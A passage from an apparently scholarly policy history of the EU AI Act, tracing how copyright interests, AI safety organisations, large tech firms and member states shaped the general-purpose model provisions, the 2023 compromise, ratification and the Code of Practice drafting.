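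This plan suited both groups and spared them from competing, because copyright duties would apply broadly while the most demanding safety duties would apply only to the most capable models. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall in the top category. The final Act divides duties in a similar way.

Large technology companies objected to both the copyright and the safety requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained some of their position papers from the Swedish government. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the copyright disclosure duty, which Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta thought the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Microsoft also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column format, with Meta's preferred wording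 in the fourth column.

The companies disagreed about tiers, however. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft told governments that the Act should focus only on the most capable category of models. A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject that category. Microsoft's position might have satisfied some safety advocates while leaving most models with no duties to rightsholders.

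Some safety advocates wanted narrow rules. Daniel Privitera, who led the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, argued for limiting strict rules to the strongest models in an interview with Visser (*AI Act*, 2023). The Future of Life Institute had argued the opposite in July, warning against putting general-purpose systems into separate classes. There is no sign that any safety organisation offered to give up the copyright duties to get what it wanted.

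Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials reported in 2023. Of these, 84 (87 percent) were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share of the Commission's 2023 meetings lower, at 78 percent.

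These figures show that industry had far more access than nonprofits, which helps explain why small safety organisations relied on public letters and ready-made legal text. They don't show how much AI developers gained from that access. The study's categories include trade associations, and many rightsholders' organisations are trade associations, so some of the "industry" meetings may have been with publishers or record companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws stronger conclusions than the numbers alone support, but the position papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted.

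### The non-paper of France, Germany and Italy

On 7 November, Spain proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, including access to the models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Two days later, governments in a Council working group opposed any regulation of foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) described this as a sudden reversal, particularly by Germany, France and Italy. On 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

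Italy, France and Germany then explained their reasoning in a non-paper (an informal document that governments circulate to test or promote a position) titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks arise from use. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT, but opposed "un-tested norms" and any two-tier approach for the foundation models behind them.

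The governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a short document about a model's capabilities and limits. Its contents would follow best practice among developers and could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke their codes' transparency rules and did not correct the problem.

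| What campaigners wanted | Who wanted it | What the three governments offered |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of models | Safety organisations | Companies' own test results on a model card |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | The Spanish presidency and some safety advocates | No second tier |
| Records or lists of training content | Rightsholders | Nothing on copyright or training data |
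| Binding duties with penalties | Both groups | Codes of conduct, with sanctions possible later |

The governments' objection to untested norms had some merit. AI Now's April policy brief had also warned that methods for evaluating models were in dispute, and nobody had yet enforced duties like those in Article 28b. But this is a better argument for adjustable standards than for an exemption. It also doesn't apply to training records, since a company can record what it copied even if scientists disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. An exemption would still have removed the rightsholders' clause, even though the objection was mostly about other duties.

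The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that model cards dated from 2019 and were already widely used, so requiring them would change little. It added that companies could interpret codes as they liked or leave them, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation. It repeated its 2022 argument about the burden on smaller firms, and said that the European Digital SME Alliance had made the same point on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. The institute thus looked for support among small businesses and did not mention rightsholders in its argument.

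### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Most accounts attribute the U-turn partly to two start-ups. Mistral, a French company founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy and a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, led its lobbying. O had written that the Act's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models, and had helped start an open letter from 150 companies opposing those provisions. The other start-up, Germany's Aleph Alpha, had money from SAP and Bosch and strong support from the German government, according to *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023).

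Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in 2024 that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* likewise gives O a key role in the French government's position. These accounts are plausible, and the firms clearly had access and motive, but the governments also had their own motives. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, told officials and industry representatives from the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. A government that already held this view may have used the two firms as examples as much as it followed their instructions.

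Safety campaigners also criticized O's role. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued with him on X and objected to former ministers lobbying on issues they had handled in office.

### Industry opposes both sets of duties at once

Trade associations welcomed the governments' move. On 23 November, 33 digital industry bodies signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency, and said that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". They warned that compliance for a single AI product could cost a firm of 50 employees well over €300,000. That figure was for companies putting AI-enabled products on the market, so it doesn't show what Article 28b would have cost a model developer.

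Four days later, six groups representing European and international technology companies (BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI) published *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (DOT Europe, 2023). They argued that the criteria for "high impact" models had no clear link to risk and needed a proper scientific basis. They also opposed extra copyright requirements, which they considered out of place in a law on health, safety and fundamental rights, and correctly complained that lawmakers had added these duties late and without an impact assessment.

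The two industry statements contain nearly the same sentence on copyright. The signatories of both say that the EU's framework already has provisions that "can help address AI-related copyright issues", and give the text and data mining exception and its opt-out as the example. One group probably copied from the other, or both used the same draft. Shared wording like this would show cooperation between safety organisations and rightsholders, if it existed in their statements.

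The industry associations attacked the tier for powerful models and the copyright duties in the same short letters, treating them as one problem, which neither group of their opponents did. A safety organisation or publisher reading these letters could see that it had a potential ally in the other group.

### The replies from authors and experts

Rightsholders reacted quickly to the non-paper. In their statement of 23 November, the creative workers said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace real obligations with light self-regulation. The next day Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 German-language organisations of authors and translators, wrote to the leaders of Germany, France and Italy. In *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* (2023), the network objected that the three governments planned no sanctions for "safety incidents",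 in which it included breaches of copyright and data protection. It also mentioned discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and climate change.

The network called a copyright breach a safety incident, describing its own complaint in the AI Act's vocabulary as the authors' associations had done in April. Its central demand, for binding law with penalties instead of codes, was the same as the Future of Life Institute's in the same month. But it did not ask for capability tests or outside assessments, and it wrote nothing about weapons or loss of control.

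On 27 November, authors, artists, publishers, producers and collecting societies presented a joint appeal for binding AI laws at a copyright conference in Berlin. According to *11. Internationale Urheberrechtskonferenz* (George, 2023), an official from the German culture commissioner's office called transparency about training data decisive, while one from the justice ministry stressed that the duties had to be workable and reasonable. So the German government was less united than the non-paper suggested. Axel Voss MEP doubted that companies could rely on Article 4 for machine learning, because nobody had discussed AI when lawmakers wrote it. A Commission official disagreed and said its opt-out let rightsholders protect themselves.

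The philosopher Luciano Floridi and a group of mostly academics also wrote to the same three leaders on 26 November, in AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that self-regulation rewards companies that neglect safety at the expense of those that comply, and that a patchwork of company rules would cost everyone more. They named discrimination, privacy and national security among the dangers, but not copyright. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) describes another letter, in which researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations supported Spain's tiers. The institute, which signed the letter, is mainly concerned with monopoly power, so opposition to the non-paper extended beyond safety organisations.

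### Did ControlAI defeat the exemption?

ControlAI, a group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, campaigned against the non-paper in November and December. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists having "defeated" the exemption among its achievements. The exemption did fail, as the December agreement kept binding duties on model makers, but this does not establish that ControlAI caused the outcome.

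Its most visible contribution was an opinion poll. YouGov surveyed 1,052 to 1,136 adults in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 21 to 28 November. More than two thirds in each country agreed that the Act should require the creators of foundation models to prove them safe, according to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). More than 80 percent thought creators should be wholly or partly responsible for resulting harm. But people readily agree that companies should prove their products safe, and the published results give little evidence of how they would weigh this against costs or the prospects of European firms.

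The timing makes it less likely that the poll had a large effect. Parliament's negotiators had walked out on 10 November, before YouGov began polling. In the week before Meyer's article of 27 November, Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Meyer also describes a compromise text from the Commission that would require developers of particularly powerful models to document them and submit to official monitoring. The poll was still under way on 27 November, so its results cannot have prompted that text.

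They could still have influenced the later stages. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reports that member states' ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models on 1 December, with France, Germany and Italy still opposed to Spain's approach. ControlAI may also have lobbied effectively in private. But Parliament's refusal to accept the exemption was a more obvious obstacle, since no AI Act could pass without Parliament's agreement.

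ControlAI's other claim, that it drew media and public attention to the issue, is easier to support. Davies's Euronews article, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, covered both the poll and the letter from Floridi's group. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that ControlAI helped make an already troubled position politically harder to defend.

### Parallel pressure, but no alliance

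There is no known joint statement, shared amendment or record of a coordinated meeting between rightsholders and safety organisations from these six months. All twelve associations that signed the GESAC statement represent creators, publishers, producers or other rightsholders. Only press organisations signed the press letter, and no rightsholders' organisation signed the letter from Floridi's group. George's account of the Berlin conference, which had 28 speakers, mentions no safety organisation.

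The two sides came closest to sharing text in their proposals for how companies should keep records. The press organisations wanted systems to "automatically record" training content, and Brakel and Uuk wanted them to enable "automatic recording of events". But Brakel and Uuk took their idea from Article 12 of the AI bill, which already required logs for high-risk systems, and the press organisations may well have adapted the same article. The records would also have served different purposes. The press organisations' records would have listed what a company had copied, while Brakel and Uuk's would have helped trace failures after release.

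The two groups had a common contact in Voss, who had taken up the Future of Life Institute's definition in 2022 and spoke at the rightsholders' conference in 2023. Parliament's position kept both sets of duties in Article 28b, so its negotiators could defend them together without any agreement between the lobbies. Each side could argue for its own part and rely on Parliament to defend the whole article, which may be one reason why no alliance formed.

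The two groups also wanted companies to disclose information to different people. Safety advocates wanted inspection by outside assessors, and copyright interests wanted records open to rightsholders. A joint campaign would have had to defend both demands while three large governments were objecting to burdens on companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory came closest to combining the two agendas. It criticised the companies for resisting both copyright disclosure and external checks, and used The Future Society's work on risks from advanced models. But it argued that talk of existential risk helped technology companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting from harms AI was already causing. So although it could defend outside audits alongside safety groups, it was unlikely to adopt their main concern.

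The older alliance between safety and fundamental-rights organisations was also less visible by the end. Amnesty International criticised the three governments over foundation models in late November. But a last appeal to the negotiators on 8 December, from 70 civil society groups and 34 individuals, was about police use of AI, according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

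## The compromise of December 2023 and its ratification

The last trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act on Friday. According to Agence Europe, they had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in the first 22 hours. Those rules were close to the tiers that Spain had proposed in October. France, Germany and Italy did not get the exemption they wanted, but they had two months to try again before the governments voted.

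### What every provider must do

Article 53(1), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces in full, gives providers four tasks:

- (a) Keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and the results of evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- (b) Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
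- (c) Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, including through "state-of-the-art technologies".
- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary of training data has to be public. The AI Office checks that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary, but recital 108 rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. A novelist who finds a suspicious dataset in a summary still has to go to court under ordinary copyright law.

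Recital 109 reduces the duties of some developers. People who develop models for scientific research or as a hobby are exempt, and small companies may comply in simpler ways. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a particular purpose) is responsible only for its own changes and often does not count as a provider. Under the Commission's later guidelines, summarised in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the usual test for being a provider is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

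### The extra duties and the compute threshold

Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and the national authorities, and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

A model falls into this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The total number of these operations is known as training compute. The threshold was a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the note that ambassadors received before their vote, records that Parliament had wanted a lower threshold and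 the governments had wanted 10^26.

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the amount of training data. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what the Act is meant to address. If engineers find better training methods, a model below the compute threshold can match the capabilities of an older one above it.

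To deal with this problem, the Act requires the Commission to adapt the threshold as technology changes. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on such things as the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. A provider above the threshold can contest its classification. Safety organisations might want the Commission to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while France wanted a higher one so that fewer companies would be covered.

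### The open-source exemption

Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Article 53(2) exempts these developers from the documentation duties in points (a) and (b) if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and if they also publish the model's architecture and information on its use. The reasoning is that a regulator or a downstream firm can examine an open model directly.

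A publisher can't learn much about training data from a model's published weights, since they include no list of sources. Recital 104 gives this as the reason providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The open-model exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk, since publishing the weights does not reduce that risk.

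Developers who make money from a model also lose the exemption. Under recital 103, making money includes selling the model, charging for technical support, or using people's personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting the model in a public repository doesn't count as making money.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many different tasks competently, which gives developers little to measure. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.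 Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation that spring. It raised the figure after concluding that those of its example models that fell below 10^23 came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it thought the Act was not meant to cover. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

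The threshold is only an indication, and a model that exceeds it may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission's examples of such models, each trained with 10^24 operations, include one that transcribes speech, one that plays chess and one that composes music from prompts and lyrics.

The music example matters to rightsholders because a company whose model only writes songs competes directly with songwriters and probably trained on their work. Under the guidelines, it would usually need neither a copyright policy nor a summary, though copyright law still applies to it. The gap exists because legislators put the copyright duties in a chapter about general-purpose AI, where the test is how many things a model can do.

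### Three models compared

Suppose three companies each release a model that writes text and is good at many tasks. Two of the models are open-weight, with a licence that qualifies for the exemption, and their makers earn nothing from them.

| Model | Documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Copyright policy and summary, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Risk duties, Article 55(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, 10^24 operations | No | Yes | No |
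| Closed, 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight, 5 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two smaller models used ten times the compute that normally makes a model general-purpose, and a tenth of what would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. One of them is open, so its maker does not have to prepare documentation for regulators and downstream firms. If the maker began to charge for the model or forbade users to modify it, it would have the same duties as the closed model's maker. The largest model used five times the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so its openness does not exempt its maker from anything. The maker could argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could designate either of the smaller models as posing systemic risk, but these would be exceptions.

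The copyright duties apply to all three companies, but the risk duties apply to only one. The difference is larger in practice because the compute threshold for risk duties is a hundred times the threshold for copyright duties, and every general-purpose model between the two normally has copyright duties but no risk duties. In January 2024, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies then subject to the strict rules at "a handful".

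### From codes of conduct to Article 56

In their November non-paper, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models. Article 56 keeps the code but bases it on binding rules.

Other parts of the governments' proposal also have counterparts in the Act. The governments wanted no penalties to apply at first. The Act provides for fines, but the Commission cannot impose them on model providers during the first year the rules apply, and models already on the market get two more years to comply. The governments also favoured European technical standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. Under Article 53, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply.

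This resemblance doesn't prove that the non-paper produced Article 56. The EU already had a code on disinformation, so the idea was familiar in Brussels, and the Commission or Parliament could have suggested it to end the deadlock. Still, the three governments could recognize part of their proposal in the result.

The Council and the Commission gave different accounts of who would write these codes. The Council's officials wrote in their note that industry would develop them with help from the AI Office, that national governments would take part, and that civil society and academics could also join. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* states that industry, scientists, civil society and others would develop them together with the Commission. If a code proved inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead, which gave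 companies a reason to produce an acceptable code and everyone else a reason to take part.

### What each group gained and lost

The final text gave rightsholders more than Parliament's June text had on several points. Parliament had required only makers of generative AI to summarize their training content, and only the copyrighted material in it, which critics had called unworkable. The final text requires a summary of all training content for every general-purpose model. It also added the requirement for a copyright policy. But Article 53 has no equivalent of Parliament's duty to build in safeguards against illegal output, and under recital 107 the AI Office is to take trade secrets into account. Article 53(1)(c) also refers by number to the text and data mining opt-out, which some creative workers had asked lawmakers not to mention.

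Safety organisations lost Parliament's requirement that every foundation model developer identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The final Act requires this only of the few whose models are above the threshold. It also does not make outside assessment compulsory, and it omits Parliament's references to interpretability and corrigibility. But the organisations gained mandatory reporting of serious incidents and a central regulator, which was closer to the EU agency that the Future of Life Institute had wanted than a set of national authorities would have been. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the AI Office to possible risks. For groups worried mainly about the most capable models, this was arguably better than Parliament's text, which applied broad and rather vague duties to all developers.

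Fundamental-rights organisations gained less from this chapter. Parliament had wanted every developer to check its datasets for bias and consider risks to rights. Under the final Act, the developer of a model trained with 10^24 operations has no such duty for the model itself, although stricter rules apply if someone builds a high-risk product with it.

Compared with Parliament's text, the compromise most benefited companies below the threshold, which escaped the risk duties completely. The largest developers avoided compulsory outside audits, but they kept the risk duties and came under a regulator in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless concluded that the large technology companies developing the most advanced systems had "scored a major victory".

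Copyright duties had spread to all general-purpose models while risk duties shrank to a few, but this was probably not a trade between the two interests. Spain had already combined broad copyright duties with narrow safety duties in October, before the non-paper, and the duties differed in scope because they served different purposes. No known document or participant's account describes the two changes as part of one deal.

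### Germany and the letter of January 2024

The governments still had to approve the deal. In December, France, Germany and Italy declined to endorse it at a meeting of deputy ambassadors because they had not seen the final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. A bill fails in the Council if at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population withhold their support. The three countries together met the population threshold, so they needed one more to block the deal.

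Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, gave governments little room to change the Act. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv, describes a "take-it-or-leave-it" vote on a text whose operative articles the negotiators had already locked. Governments could try to influence the recitals, but reopening the articles risked losing Parliament's agreement. Belgium also kept to a tight timetable, partly to limit last-minute lobbying. That concern had some basis, since sources told Insurance Journal (2024) that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying their governments over the Act.

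On 26 January, a week before the vote, Germany's creative industries asked Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four other members of the government to approve "the present draft". Initiative Urheberrecht (the Copyright Initiative), an umbrella group of 44 associations representing some 140,000 authors and performers, made the appeal with press, publishing, film and music associations and collecting societies. Its *Open letter to the Federal Government* (2024) called the compromise "the absolute minimum level of protection" and denied that it overregulated technology companies.

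Katharina Uppenbrink, the initiative's managing director, said in the accompanying press release that the transparency duties did not go far enough but pointed in the right direction. More than 60 organisations signed the letter, including the music collecting society GEMA, the German Trade Union Confederation and a guild of board-game designers, but no safety organisations. The letter has a line about companies leaving "risks for society" unpunished, but it does not mention testing powerful models or systemic risk.

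Four days later, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that his government would support the Act. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence* attributes the change to Wissing's party, the liberal FDP, dropping its objections, and reports that Wissing claimed to have won improvements for smaller firms. Bertuzzi adds that the other coalition parties had left Wissing isolated. Neither account mentions copyright or credits the letter with the decision.

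Parts of German industry also wanted Germany to approve the Act. appliedAI, an initiative that helps companies such as BMW and Siemens adopt AI, warned on 27 January that a German abstention could set off a "domino effect" in other countries. Its *Stellungnahme zum EU AI Act* (2024) argued that having no Act would be worse for business than having this one, because national laws would fill the gap. The country's AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2024), disliked the Act's definition of AI but also asked whether failure would cause more damage. A minister from a pro-business party probably found these arguments easier to accept than the artists' letter, though the letter would have helped coalition colleagues who already wanted to approve the Act.

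### What France wanted

Without Germany's support, France had little hope of blocking the Act. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France considered the copyright transparency duty for models too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low. It was therefore trying to weaken the main gains of both rightsholders and safety organisations.

On copyright, the French economy ministry shared the developers' concern about business secrets. In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, Mangin reports a related idea from late January, that cultural workers might be paid for the use of their work without all of it becoming public. But the French government was divided. Bertuzzi reports that the culture ministry opposed the economy ministry's position because it wanted to protect rightsholders, and that the interior ministry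 liked the Act's exceptions for the police.

On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 EU countries approved the text. Open Future concluded that France had backed down on both points, but the French economy ministry told reporters that "we have been heard". According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France had secured regular updates to the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital.

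Both provisions were already in the text that the ambassadors received on 26 January, so they were not last-minute concessions, though France may have won them earlier that month, while officials were still working on the recitals. At the vote, France obtained a declaration from the Commission. France described the declaration in a statement that May, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Commission promised to adopt a template for the training-content summary, with guidelines that would balance business confidentiality against the rights of copyright holders, and to update the criteria for classifying models as technology advanced.

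Open Future was right that the articles had not changed, but the ministry had still gained something. France had moved both disputes into the implementation of the Act, where the Commission would decide how much a summary had to reveal and where to set the threshold. French rightsholders don't seem to have seen this as a defeat. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a statement issued by the French collecting society ADAGP on the day of the vote, praises the Act for its copyright and transparency obligations.

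Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May, as Gstrein and colleagues record.

### Did rightsholders protect the frontier-risk rules?

Safety organisations campaigned for the same vote. On 30 January, The Future Society urged governments to approve the Act and praised both the summaries of training data and the testing of models with systemic risk. The same day, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) warned that blocking or delaying the Act would take the EU "back to square one", and described general-purpose models as a potential "single point of failure" for the many people who rely on them. Germany also announced its support that day, so neither appeal can have done much to change its position.

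More than 200 creative-sector organisations from across Europe made their own appeal on 1 February in the Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Joint statement* (2024). They called the duties on general-purpose models "light-touch" and a minimum to build on. By then France was the main government left to persuade.

Within a week of each other, the safety groups and the rightsholders issued separate statements asking governments to approve the text, and there is no sign that they coordinated. The form of the vote made this parallel pressure more useful to safety organisations than it would otherwise have been. Governments could not approve Article 53 and strike out Article 55, so everyone who asked for approval was defending both, and rightsholders were in effect lobbying for model evaluations.

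The rightsholders probably made little difference in Germany, given coalition politics and the support from industry. Their influence is easier to see in France, where the culture ministry argued against the economy ministry within the government. A less divided France might have fought harder or longer, but even there, Germany's decision probably mattered more than the rightsholders did.

The protection was also accidental, because the German signatories had asked for approval "without further restrictions to the detriment of artists", and a government could have weakened Article 55 alone without going against that request. If Belgium had let governments reopen the articles, France could have offered to leave the copyright duties intact in exchange for a higher compute threshold, and nothing in the letter suggests that the signatories would have objected.

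## Who took part in drafting the Code of Practice, and on what terms

The Act left the detail of both sets of duties to the Code of Practice, which was due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office at first favoured drafting the code in private and opened the process only after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft by the Washington think tank CSIS.

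On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited outsiders to join the drafting and opened a public consultation, which received 427 submissions. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, and civil society organisations needed a presence there and a legitimate interest in the subject. Academics and others with relevant expertise could take part from anywhere.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, which the AI Office held online on 30 September. CSIS reports that more than two thirds were academics and individual experts, 21 percent were from industry and 4 percent were from model providers. Civil society organisations therefore made up at most about a tenth. The figures do not list rightsholders separately, so some rightsholders may be counted under "industry".

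The AI Office published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. Each draft led to another round of meetings and written comments. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. National governments had fought hard over these duties in 2023 but played only a small part in drafting the Code. Their representatives on the European AI Board could advise, but the Board did not form its group on general-purpose models until the end of 2024, after drafting had begun.

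### Four working groups and 13 chairs

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They also led the discussions and worked through the submissions. The AI Office chose them from people who had put themselves forward, and did not pay them.

| Working group | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Copyright: Alexander Peukert (law, Frankfurt), Céline Castets-Renard (law, Ottawa). Transparency: Nuria Oliver (computer science, Alicante), Rishi Bommasani (computer science, Stanford) |
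| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald (AI research, Vienna), Marta Ziosi (AI governance, Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (systems design, independent) |
| 3. Technical measures to reduce systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio (computer science, Montréal), Daniel Privitera (AI policy, Berlin), Nitarshan Rajkumar (computer science and AI policy, Cambridge) |
| 4. Companies' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, Stanford), Markus Anderljung (AI governance, Centre for the Governance of AI), Anka Reuel (computer science, Stanford) |

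Of the 13 chairs, only the two for copyright were lawyers. Most of the others were computer scientists or AI governance researchers, and a majority of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU.

Some chairs working on risk already shared the safety organisations' main concern. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, and Privitera had argued that year for concentrating strict rules on the strongest models. No chair came from an organisation of authors, performers or publishers. The AI Office selected the chairs for their independence as well as their expertise, so their backgrounds aren't evidence of bias. But safety organisations could expect several drafters to take severe risks seriously without much persuasion, so they probably needed outside allies less than rightsholders did.

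Three of the four groups worked on Article 55, while the fourth covered both copyright and technical documentation. Peukert later wrote that this structure had little basis in the Act. The documentation and copyright duties serve different purposes and apply differently to open-source models, while the three risk groups split duties that the Act sets out in a single article. The copyright and transparency chairs soon wrote separate sections, and the three risk groups ended up with a joint one.

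The AI Office planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all four groups and make their drafts consistent, but never did. Peukert thinks this is partly why the groups diverged. By the third draft, the copyright section was in dense legal language, while the safety section ran to 61 pages and included drawings and a glossary. The AI Office published the sections as separate documents and later let companies sign some chapters without the others.

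The chairs could adopt a measure that most participants disliked, and according to Peukert they did. Committees that write European technical standards, by contrast, have to seek consensus. Participants in the Code had no vote, so even a large coalition had to persuade a few experts.

Rightsholders also had to follow a second process, for the training-content summary. The Act lists the summary among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office decided to write the template itself. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office showed participants its preliminary ideas once and took written comments until 31 January 2025. So the working group that discussed copyright did not draft the disclosure document that rightsholders had sought since 2023.

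### Who could talk to the chairs

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and others followed in each round. The European Commission justified them by saying that providers were the Code's "main addressees". CSIS predicted in November 2024 that the most candid and important exchanges would happen in these workshops, because providers were such a small part of the plenary.

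The fullest account of the other participants' experience is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying. It draws on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. The report found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said these organisations did not receive the promised minutes either.

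These organisations could attend working-group meetings and plenaries, but they had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool. Other participants could vote for questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, participants couldn't unmute themselves or write to each other in a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis.

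The timetable was hard on small organisations. They had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, and sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they saw the document under discussion. The third draft arrived without notice after a delay of nearly a month. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure".

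Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told them that only minor changes were possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared that the Code would become weaker without them, although their presence would also make it look more legitimate.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers in the plenary, but most of them had little influence there because few participants could speak.

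### The Commission's answer and Peukert's

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could contribute equally and by the same routes (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim that everyone had the same routes is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops reserved for providers.

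Peukert, writing after the Code was finished, concedes that providers were in a privileged position and argues that the Act justifies it. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". The duties also bind only providers, and only providers can sign the Code. Peukert adds that they know best how their technology works and what its limits are, and that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

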